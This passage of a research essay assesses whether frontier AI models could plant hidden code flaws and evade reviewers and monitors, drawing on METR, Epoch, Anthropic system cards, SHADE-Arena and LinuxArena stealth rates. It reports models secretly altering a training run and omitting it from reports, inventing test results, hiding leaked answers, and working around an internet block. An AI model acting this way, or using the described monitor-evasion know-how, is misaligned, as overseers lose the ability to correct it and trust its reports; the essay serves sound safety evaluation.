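Internal company data suggest that the real gap may be wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Yet OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If the two figures describe similar work, the agents complete nearly half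 of fairly long tasks but also often fail short ones.

Naam acknowledges three reasons to discount the comparison: some of the tasks people gave the agents may have been impossible, Anthropic's models may be further ahead, and the benchmark index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. Even if all three are right, METR's 50% figure is not a good measure of reliability.

A saboteur risks more from a hidden flaw that causes visible trouble than from a program that doesn't work. Reviewers send back broken programs from honest agents all the time, but visible trouble may lead someone to investigate, as Andres Freund did with the XZ backdoor. METR's tests measure how often a model's programs don't work. They don't directly measure how often a model would plant a flaw that worked as intended and caused no symptoms.

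### Work in real codebases

METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to people and agents who have never seen the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knew the codebase might need much less. A subtle change to a large system depends on knowledge that these tasks leave out, such as how one component relies on another and what colleagues agreed about it months ago.

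METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports, for example, that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real repairs to open-source projects. The maintainers objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of the project's conventions.

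That matters for sabotage because the code has to work and also look as if it belongs in the project. Maintainers will ask more questions about an agent's changes if they are often clumsy. But the maintainers objected to the code's quality, so the result doesn't show how many security flaws they would have noticed.

OpenAI's internal results also vary greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Both kinds of work involve a real company's systems, where a hidden flaw could matter a great deal. The agents were unreliable at the harder coding tasks even when they weren't trying to sabotage them.

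The newest models are better but have similar weaknesses. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. It also occasionally misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than another Claude model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment largely on one training-speed task and on information from Anthropic.

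Benchmarks can also miss differences that appear in actual jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better human work.

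These are research tasks, so they don't directly test editing a large codebase. The habits could still be a problem for a saboteur, which would need to notice when its own work looked wrong to somebody else. There is no automatic test for that, so METR's recent tests of judgement are perhaps a closer comparison than its coding tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

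### What Mythos Preview found in old code

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a way of using it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model was a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US policy research centre CSIS, describes the model finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, without a person guiding each step.

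Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some of those flaws had survived for many years in heavily tested software. Skilled people had reviewed and used the code all that time. The XZ backdoor, by contrast, went undetected for less than five weeks after release.

If honest mistakes can go unnoticed for years, a planted flaw that gets through review doesn't prove that its author understood the reviewer or planned a careful deception. The reviewer may have missed it in the same way that reviewers miss accidental bugs. Researchers need to compare planted flaws with ordinary bugs before they can conclude that a model is skilled at concealment.

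The survival of old flaws doesn't show that planting one is easy. Programmers have made an enormous number of mistakes in these systems, and the flaws Mythos Preview found are among those left after reviewers and testers removed many others. To estimate the chance that a new flaw would last, researchers would have to know how many similar flaws people had introduced and how many they had caught early, and they can't work out either number from the surviving flaws alone.

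### What was and wasn't a leap

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and combined the results of about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were near the top score on several tests.

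The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found that the model had improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. It completed one of AISI's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, while other models never did. That success rate is impressive for an attacker with many tries, but it would be poor for an agent that had one chance and wanted nobody to notice.

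Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. The best models already scored close to the maximum on every benchmark it knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had made public. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. A sharp rise in searching would have produced more discoveries even if the model were no better at finding flaws than its predecessors.

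Companies in the programme reported encouraging results, but they didn't run controlled comparisons with older models on the same budget. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

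Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because it is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was noticeably better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but curl could also have had few flaws left to find. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised. That doesn't mean a small model could have found them, because recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

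Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that it was unclear how much it had advanced in finding flaws on a fixed budget. Its advantage there probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Mythos 5 was only modestly better on cybersecurity tests.

Exploit skill matters for sabotage mainly because it shows that a model can predict what software will do in unusual conditions. The benchmarks start from existing flaws, so they don't test whether a model can write a useful new feature with a flaw in it, or make the change look natural to the project's maintainers. These results make it hard to argue that the best models lack the necessary security knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that a model could use that knowledge in a pull request.

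### How much human reviewers notice

Controlled studies of people reviewing code are older and smaller than the tests of models. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. None of them found all the confirmed vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more effective. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

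Those developers knew they were looking for security flaws. Most reviewers are also thinking about whether the change works, whether they can understand it and how soon a colleague needs it. Braz and colleagues tested how much a reviewer's focus matters in *Less is More* (2022), an online experiment with 150 participants. Asking reviewers to concentrate on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the change, brought no significant further improvement.

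The second result is more useful for thinking about sabotage because it shows that reviewers may miss flaws they are capable of finding. A catch rate measured during ordinary review can therefore underestimate what the same people would notice after a warning, and a model's chance of getting a flaw past a given reviewer isn't fixed.

Neither experiment involved an author who had studied the reviewer and was trying to deceive them. Participants also reviewed unfamiliar code, while a maintainer may know a project well enough to notice an odd change. The first difference would make sabotage at a company harder to catch and the second would make it easier, so the studies can't provide a catch rate for a company in 2026. They do show that an approved change may still contain a serious flaw.

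### Models as reviewers

Models can examine far more code than people can, and the Glasswing results suggest that they find flaws people have missed. But the companies had large budgets and were searching finished software, while an automated reviewer at a busy company may get one change and a few minutes of computing time. Anthropic estimates that Claude's reviews would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That estimate is for work closer to routine review, and it is much less impressive than the discoveries of old flaws in famous software.

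The time spent on false alarms also matters. Four of the five problems that Mythos Preview reported in curl weren't real vulnerabilities. The maintainers could easily check five reports, and they remarked on how few false alarms there were. At a company that merges thousands of changes, an automated reviewer with the same proportion of mistakes might report more problems than people could investigate, depending on how often it reported one.

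A reviewer that can write exploits can show a flaw doing harm on a test machine, which gives people evidence they can confirm. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises few false alarms. Only a reviewer can run such tests openly, so the leap in exploit writing may help defenders more than saboteurs.

### Whether the saboteur or the reviewer gains more

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it isn't obvious which role benefits more as the model improves. The writer can choose where and when to insert a flaw and knows it is there, while the reviewer has to consider every change. But the reviewer can check the code many times, and several copies can do so at once. Copies of one model might all overlook the same flaw, which would make the extra passes less useful than they seem.

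The longer a planted flaw has to last, the more likely reviewers are to find it. A backdoor that passed every check in January could be caught in June by a better model, or by the same model with a larger budget. The surge of discoveries during Glasswing shows how quickly flaws that had gone unnoticed for years can be found once people pay for the search. Later scans would be less of a threat to a saboteur that needed the flaw for only a few days.

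Public data can't settle which effect is larger. METR measures whether agents finish assigned work, the cybersecurity benchmarks mostly measure exploits of known flaws, and the Glasswing companies report what they found without knowing how much they missed. A better test would give one model a set of real programming jobs, some with instructions to plant a flaw, and have another model review all the changes on a fixed budget. Researchers would report the flaws the reviewer missed and the honest changes it wrongly flagged, then repeat the test as each model improved. The stealth rates in Anthropic's system cards come closer to this than anything in METR's or Epoch's results, but they measure detection by a monitor that watches the agent work rather than by a reviewer who reads the finished code.

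## Tests of keeping a secret and a consistent story

A model that can write a working flaw must also keep its purpose secret and its code, comments, reports and later answers consistent.

A model can keep a secret by writing less, but that doesn't help it keep a false story consistent, because a reviewer who asks why a change was necessary expects an answer and would find a refusal odd. Each later answer then has to match the earlier ones. Ten statements about a change make 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and twenty make 190. Honest programmers rarely have to think about consistency, because all their statements describe the same real work. Most of a saboteur's work is real too, so it would only have to invent the parts of the story about the flaw.

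Researchers have tested secrecy much more directly than consistency.

### The password test

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which it gave a model a secret password and told the model never to reveal it. The ban covered the model's reasoning as well as its replies, according to *Covert Capabilities*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A second model, set up like the investigator in the company's audits, then tried to extract the password over a long conversation.

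No recent Claude model kept the password reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and *Covert Capabilities* estimates from Anthropic's chart that it was still keeping the password after 120 turns in about 20% of conversations. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 fell close to 0% by turn 60 to 80, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by turn 30.

These rates are less reassuring for a short exchange. If the risk were the same on every turn, keeping the secret 20% of the time over 120 turns would mean a 1.3% chance of revealing it on each one. Opus 4.6 would then keep its secret through ten questions about 87% of the time. The risk probably isn't constant, since the investigator can build on earlier answers, but most code reviews are much closer to ten questions than to 120. Reviewers also don't usually know there is a secret to look for. But a saboteur might have to keep its secret through many reviews.

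Mythos Preview surprisingly did worse than Opus 4.6, an older and generally weaker model, so Anthropic considered whether it was sandbagging. In most situations Mythos Preview did about as well as the other models or slightly better. It was weaker than Opus 4.6 mainly when the investigator wrote words into the model's own side of the conversation, and Opus 4.5 had the same weakness. Anthropic thinks a model of this ability would have sandbagged less precisely, which seems reasonable. This weakness is also less relevant to sabotage, because a code reviewer can't normally write the model's replies for it.

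### Secrets in the prompt and secrets held internally

Anthropic warns that a secret may be harder to keep when it is in the prompt, but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that the network can look back at the prompt whenever it produces a token, so it can always copy the exact password. Another is that models tend to begin their reasoning by going over their instructions, which in this test means writing about the secret. If training had instead put a purpose into the model's parameters, the model would have no passage to copy or restate, and the purpose might affect only the few decisions it was relevant to.

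A model trained to keep a secret can still reveal it. One of the models that Treutlein and colleagues trained as saboteurs wrote out its hidden goal in its chain of thought.

The model also can't reread a secret that it holds only internally. This might matter little for a general aim, such as weakening a certain kind of software. A detailed plan would be harder to keep, because the model would have to work out the details again each time without writing them down.

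Anthropic suggests that a better test would be to train a hidden goal into a model and see how well the model conceals it during ordinary work. No prompt would mention the goal, so the model would have less reason to suspect a test. The training would have to avoid rewarding the model for fooling a monitor that reads its reasoning, because Anthropic thinks such rewards would produce unrealistically good scores.

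### Controlling the chain of thought

A more specific test measures how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. The newest detailed results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September. The two are the same model with different safeguards.

The model answers questions from three difficult academic benchmarks while trying to follow a simple instruction about its reasoning, such as not to mention a certain word. Its score is the share of responses in which the reasoning follows the instruction. Models often reason at length on these questions, which gives them many chances to break the instruction. Anthropic ran the test at several levels of reasoning effort, using both the original prompt and one from the UK AI Security Institute that had helped earlier Claude models control their reasoning better.

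Mythos 5.1 controlled its reasoning better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is harder to monitor than its predecessors. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on the same ability in the November system card for Mythos 5.2, so this ranking may already be out of date.

"Weak" seems right, because leaving out a word is much easier than leaving out a subject. A model that isn't allowed to write "enzyme" can still reason about enzymes under another name. The banned word also may not matter to the answer, whereas a saboteur would have to leave out what it was working on. The test is more useful for detecting a lack of ability, because a model that couldn't keep one word out of its reasoning would be unlikely to keep out a whole plan.

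Another test in the September card shows that a model may give a false reply without hiding the truth in its reasoning. The test, MASK, establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other Claude models since Mythos Preview, mostly when the operator's instructions asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its chain of thought, it acknowledged that the claim was false and judged that repeating it would do little harm, so anyone reading the reasoning would have noticed the falsehood.

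### Covert changes in a simulated laboratory

In the password and chain-of-thought tests, researchers tell a model to conceal something. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for concealment that nobody had requested. They placed models in workplace simulations run by an automated auditor and read the transcripts for harmful behaviour.

In one scenario, the model is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team plans a training run that will remove some of another model's internal representations, including ones linked to introspection. The agent starts with only a short log of earlier events and has to learn the rest from the project's messages. They show that it has already objected to the plan, that the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post, and that the training run will start at 22:00.

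In one run described by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the training run, the team would notice and probably restart it. Instead, it altered the training run so that it would finish normally without removing any of the representations. It then reported that the training run had completed successfully with no operational errors. That was true, but the report left out the alteration. The model had considered in its chain of thought whether to mention it and decided not to.

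The project lead, played by the auditor, then asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary had left out any local changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had left out the truth earlier, but now it admitted what it had done instead of inventing a false story. It later wrote that it "actively hid my actions to avoid detection" and that the questions had left it no room to lie by omission.

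The team could have found out sooner. The model had written its plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor could have read it. Some of the run's diagnostic measurements had also stayed nearly flat, as they would if the training hadn't removed anything. To keep its story consistent, the model would have had to explain those measurements too. In other runs of the scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro went further and made up the results the team expected.

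Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, secretly made an unauthorised backup in one run. The other ten models did nothing covert in their 200 runs.

Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped or altered the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11, but both told the team. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered only twice. The models overrode their instructions openly, so the results don't show whether they could have done so secretly.

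### How far the simulation can be trusted

Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by testing versions on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's rate may be high partly because the scenario suited it, and a different version might have led other models to hide what they did.

Twenty runs per model is also a small number. By the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, 11 covert runs out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and no covert runs out of 20 with a true rate as high as 16%. These ranges don't account for possible classification mistakes by GPT-5.5, and they apply only to this one scenario.

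Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have recognised the simulation. In 12 of its 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in a test, which it did more often than any other model. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show that runs mentioning a test were more or less likely to involve covert action. Lynch and colleagues chose their main example from the runs in which it didn't mention a test, but they note that it could have recognised one without saying so.

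This problem also affects Anthropic's own audits. An investigator with tools for examining internal states linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures from the November system card. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much recognizing a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

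### Leaked answers and invented results

Models sometimes give misleading accounts in ordinary coding work too, where they have no reason to work against anyone. For the September card, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the project files, for instance in a newer release of the same package. It was testing whether a model that used the solution would tell the user where it came from.

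Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. Anthropic calculates this rate both across all tasks and across only the tasks in which the model found the answer, and it isn't clear from the text which one the 70.1% is. If it covers all tasks, the rate for tasks in which the model found the answer is at least as high. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 had higher rates than Mythos 5.1. Three other recent models had lower rates, but the sample was too small for those differences to be statistically significant.

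This isn't necessarily deception, since a programmer who found a fix in a later version of the same software might use it without thinking to mention it. But reports from these models often leave out something the user would want to know. If honest agents routinely leave out relevant facts, a reviewer can't treat an omission as a sign of sabotage.

Outright false reports seem to be much rarer. Anthropic used an automated classifier to find training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks shared by several models, it flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6. The classifier flags only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. It is also most likely to miss skilful false accounts, which are the kind a saboteur would need.

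One false report came from a chat session in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 could not run code. The model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. In its testing notes, it wrote that the second one "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had not tested either strategy.

The text alone doesn't show why the model wrote this. Programmers' notes often include test results, so the model could have produced the sentence by imitating them, without representing it as false. Anthropic tried to find out by examining the model's internal state.

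### Reading an internal state in English

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used to find a planned rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6. An autoencoder learns to compress something and then rebuild it from the compressed version, which in this case is a passage of English.

One copy of the model writes this description, and another tries to rebuild the internal state from it. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt state and the original, so the description has to contain information about the original state.

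The descriptions at the words about the test runs included the phrases "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic took this as a sign that the model internally represented the results as invented.

However, the descriptions can include plausible but wrong guesses, because the training checks whether the second copy can rebuild the state, not whether every detail is true. This description also has a more innocent explanation. The conversation made it clear that the model couldn't run code, and its internal state would probably have contained that fact anyway. The description might have combined that fact with a guess about what the model was doing.

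Researchers could check this by changing the internal state and seeing whether the false claim disappears, much as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the planned rhyme.

The example also can't show how common such inventions are, because Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged and told an investigating model to look for differences between the internal states and the text. The search found several other kinds of mismatch. In some transcripts, the model left out a caveat that it internally represented as important. In others, it represented the user as having approved an action when the user hadn't. Anthropic didn't consider any of these a sign of significant misalignment.

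A case from Anthropic's August risk report is more relevant to sabotage because the chain of thought itself was misleading. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Mythos 5 agent had to collect data from a web page but was not allowed to use the internet. After the system blocked its first attempt, the agent tried again, and its reasoning described the second request as a harmless check of the connection. The autoencoder's description indicated that the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the rule. Anthropic called the behaviour clearly unacceptable.

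Someone who read only the agent's reasoning would have found an innocent explanation for the request, whereas in the Gemini simulation the reasoning revealed the plan. The agent may not have written the explanation to deceive a reader, since a model can also produce convenient justifications for what it is about to do. Deception and self-justification would both make the chain of thought less useful to a monitor, though a monitor could still compare the request with the rule.

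### Consistent deception across many files

None of these tests measures whether a model can keep a deception consistent across many files. The password test involves one secret, and the leaked-answer test covers one final message. Lynch and colleagues' laboratory scenario includes several files and some follow-up questions, but they classified what the models did and did not check whether all the models' accounts agreed. A public test of this may exist, but Anthropic's April update did not include one among its tests of covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledged that its tests don't closely match the tasks it is most concerned about.

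Another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations comes somewhat closer, although it concerns fraud rather than code. GPT-5.5 worked as an assistant on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. The founder wanted to tell investors that $180,000 was left to distribute, a figure that concealed a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 sent the notices, drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet so the total came to $180,000. It refused when the founder also asked it to change the board minutes.

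GPT-5.5 changed an email and a spreadsheet to match a false figure, but the founder had supplied the figure and pointed out the entry to remove. A saboteur working alone would have to notice which documents contradicted its story. GPT-5.5 also left contradictory evidence in place: the company's lawyer had written that nobody should send the notices until she had approved the amount.

Anthropic's audits provide little evidence about long deceptions. The September card lists very long sessions and work involving several agents among the possible blind spots of the automated audit. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no long-term strategic deception. That is somewhat reassuring, but a consistent story would be the hardest kind for the monitoring to detect.

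Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a flaw to conceal in a project that required dozens of related changes. Several reviewers would see different files and ask questions weeks apart, and the researchers would count the contradictions in the model's answers and documents. They would also need an honest model to do the same project for comparison, because honest agents leave things out and make false claims too. A saboteur's story could be imperfect, as Jia Tan's was, as long as it contained no more contradictions than reviewers were used to seeing.

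## Hidden side tasks in Anthropic's system cards

The password test measures only whether a model can keep quiet. Anthropic also runs tests in which a model must do a job, complete a harmful side task and avoid detection by a monitor in one session. It publishes the results in system cards, the documents released with its new models that describe how it tested them.

In July, Anthropic said the tests indicate whether a model could undermine the company's audits or internal monitoring by doing unwanted things rarely or stealthily. If a model became too good at this, Anthropic could no longer trust its evidence about how the model behaves.

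### An assigned job, a side task and a monitor

The main test, SHADE-Arena, has 24 tasks. Each combines a long assigned job with a side task, and evaluators tell the model to complete both without looking suspicious to a monitor. The stealth rate is the share of attempts in which the model completes the side task and the monitor's suspicion score stays below a set threshold.

LinuxArena, which Redwood Research developed with EquiStamp, is closer to the work Anthropic gives its own agents. The model operates a real Linux machine to do a programming or system administration job, and its side task might be to copy out a credential or weaken a firewall rule. Anthropic uses a subset of LinuxArena. In June it used Minimal-LinuxBench, a subset of LinuxBench, which is a similar set of tasks that Redwood had shared privately.

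Some of these side tasks are not code sabotage. For example, a model can weaken a firewall rule without writing a new feature that a maintainer would accept. The monitor is also shown more than a code reviewer would see, so it may be harder to get past. But the test ends with the monitor's decision, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the sabotage while using the altered system, as happened with the XZ backdoor after five weeks.

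An attempt can fail because the model refuses the side task, tries but doesn't complete it, or is flagged by the monitor. All of these lower the stealth rate equally, so a rate of 5% doesn't mean the monitor caught the other 95%. Anthropic also doesn't specify in its definition whether the model has to finish its assigned job, which a real saboteur would usually have to do.

The stealth rate also depends on the monitor's threshold for flagging a transcript. A monitor that flagged every transcript would reduce the stealth rate to zero but be useless. Anthropic's description of the tests doesn't include the share of honest transcripts that the monitor would flag at the same threshold, so it is hard to tell how many false alarms a company would have to handle to get the same protection.

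### Results from April to September

In April, Claude Mythos Preview had a stealth rate of about 4–5% on SHADE-Arena when the monitor could read its reasoning, according to *shade arena*, an online summary of part of its system card. That was the highest of any model tested. *Covert Capabilities*, a page on the same site, gives 0–3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Mythos Preview did better than the older models only when they had room to reason at length and the monitor could see their reasoning. Otherwise, they all did about equally well. In their longer visible reasoning, the older models wrote about the side task on nearly every attempt and the monitor caught them, while Mythos Preview mostly wrote about the assigned job. Its advantage in April therefore seems to have come more from hiding the side task than from technical skill.

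Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, was worse at hiding the side task. Anthropic reported that it attempted the task in nearly every run and was the only model that never refused when it could reason at length. But its stealth rate was close to zero because it nearly always mentioned the task where the monitor could see it. The instructions prohibited this and warned that the monitor would read the model's reasoning.

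When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, Mythos 5 had a stealth rate of 14.4%, about the same as Mythos Preview's 15.5%. Mythos 5 could do some of the side tasks without its actions looking suspicious, but its reasoning revealed what it was doing. On Minimal-LinuxBench, its stealth rate was zero against a monitor that reasoned before scoring.

Claude Opus 5 scored 4–5% on SHADE-Arena in July and under 1% on LinuxArena. A model can evidently get better at harmful tasks without getting much better at hiding them, since Opus 5 completed LinuxArena's side tasks more often than other recent Opus models, but the monitor caught nearly all of those attempts.

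The rates in the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 were much higher. On SHADE-Arena, Anthropic measured a stealth rate of 16–17% when the monitor could see the model's reasoning and about 25% when it could not. On LinuxArena, where the monitor always saw the reasoning, the rate was 13% with extended thinking (the setting that lets a model reason at length before acting) and about 22% without it. The LinuxArena rates were the highest of any model Anthropic had released.

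Anthropic had also retested the older models, and Mythos Preview now matched Mythos 5.1's 16–17% on SHADE-Arena. With its reasoning hidden, it did slightly better than Mythos 5.1. These are the SHADE-Arena results with reasoning visible:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Instructions used | Stealth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Standard | About 4–5% |
| June | Mythos 5 | Standard | Near 0% |
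| June | Mythos 5 | Best found by search | 9.2% |
| July | Opus 5 | Standard | About 4–5% |
| September | Mythos Preview | Best found by search | 16–17% |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Best found by search | 16–17% |

With only 24 tasks, small differences in this table mean little. A model that always succeeded at one task and never at the others would score 4.2%, and one that always succeeded at four would score 16.7%.

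Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5.1 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The headings in Mowshowitz's review show that the new system card's section on evasive abilities has at least nine parts, compared with four in the equivalent September section. Anthropic is apparently testing these abilities more thoroughly, and the September rates may no longer describe its best model.

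### Why the same model scored higher in September

Mythos Preview's stealth rate more than tripled between April and September. The test had changed in that time, especially the elicitation, which is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. The cards contain no indication that Anthropic had changed the model.

For the September card, Anthropic ran an automated search for instructions that would produce high stealth rates. It then tried every set of instructions, including the standard one, on every model and reported each model's best result in each condition. Anthropic attributed much of the LinuxArena result to this search. Stealth rates rose most for Mythos 5.1 and rose markedly for every other model except Claude Sonnet 5, which stayed near zero with every set of instructions.

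Anthropic also replaced the monitor with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and gave it the instructions the company uses to monitor its own agents. A stronger monitor should catch more, so this change probably held the rates down, but it could have raised them if the new instructions made the monitor more tolerant of some behaviour. Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new instructions for Mythos Preview.

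A June experiment on Mythos 5 gives cleaner evidence, because Anthropic kept the monitor the same and changed only how it elicited the behaviour. Better instructions raised the stealth rate from near zero to 9.2%. Mythos 5 mentioned the side task less in its reasoning, but didn't attempt it any more often. Anthropic concluded that the near-zero result had underestimated what the model could do.

In the same experiments, Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on records of successful, undetected sabotage from Minimal-LinuxBench and then tested it on SHADE-Arena. The training helped less than the better instructions did. The trained model also declined the side task more often, even though it was trained on examples of sabotage.

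The search for better instructions may not explain all of Mythos Preview's increase. Mythos Preview scored only about 4–5% in April, but in July Anthropic described Opus 5's 4–5% as "well below" Mythos Preview. So Mythos Preview's measured rate seems to have risen somewhat before the September search, perhaps because of smaller changes to the test or because rates based on 24 tasks are noisy.

A stealth rate is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model could do against that monitor, because the model might be able to do better than the search found. The near-zero rates from June, for example, would have been badly misleading as a measure of ability.

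Reporting the best of several noisy results inflates the figure slightly. If a model's true rate were 15% under each of five sets of instructions, and each measurement had a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the five would average about 18.5%. This effect is much too small to explain a rise from near zero to 9.2%, but it could account for a few points of the September rates.

The comparison between models may also be slightly unfair. If Anthropic ran the search mainly on Mythos 5.1, the resulting instructions would probably suit that model best and exaggerate its lead on LinuxArena.

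A lower bound on a model's ability can still overestimate how well it would do on its own. A model that tried to sabotage something for its own reasons would have no evaluator to find the best instructions for it. It would have to keep its purpose out of its reasoning without being told to, which Mythos 5 couldn't do reliably even with instructions. Results under the standard instructions may be closer to what such a model would manage, unless its training had happened to teach it to hide its purpose this way.

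### Success with little written reasoning

Mythos 5.1 needed very little written reasoning to complete hidden side tasks. With the instructions that worked best for it on SHADE-Arena, it completed about as many side tasks and went undetected about as often whether Anthropic turned extended thinking off, set it to low effort or set it to maximum. On LinuxArena with extended thinking off, it wrote very little and still completed the side task in about half of its attempts, more than any other model under similar limits.

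This weakens the claim that sabotage needs a chain of thought, at least for side tasks of this difficulty. It also supports METR's objection about "instinctual" misaligned reasoning.

But the SHADE-Arena comparison doesn't show whether long reasoning would have helped Mythos 5.1. Even at maximum effort, the model wrote very little under those instructions, so the three settings were nearly the same. The comparison shows only that the model could manage without long reasoning.

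Evaluators also chose the side task in these tests, so the model didn't have to do most of the thinking. A model evidently doesn't need much unwritten reasoning to carry out a short harmful task, but it might need a lot to devise one.

On LinuxArena, written reasoning even seems to have made Mythos 5.1 less stealthy. Its stealth rate was 13% with extended thinking and 22% without it, most likely because extended thinking gave the monitor more to read. A company could require its deployed agents to reason at length, but that would help only if the agents wrote about what they were doing.

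The hidden-reasoning results give a rough idea of how much a monitor gains from reading the model's reasoning. For Mythos 5 under the standard instructions, reading it lowered the stealth rate from 14.4% to almost zero. For Mythos 5.1 under the best instructions, it lowered the rate by only about a third, from about 25% to 16–17%. The reduction was similar for Mythos 5 under better instructions, from 14.4% to 9.2%.

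The chain of thought is therefore excellent evidence against a model that writes down its purpose, but only modest evidence against one that doesn't. Even the modest figure may overstate its value, because models in the hidden condition could also reason freely, which may explain some of their extra success.

### What 13% means over several attempts

Anthropic points out that a large majority of attempts fail in every LinuxArena setting. The risk from a 13% stealth rate also depends on how many successes a saboteur needs and what happens after a failure.

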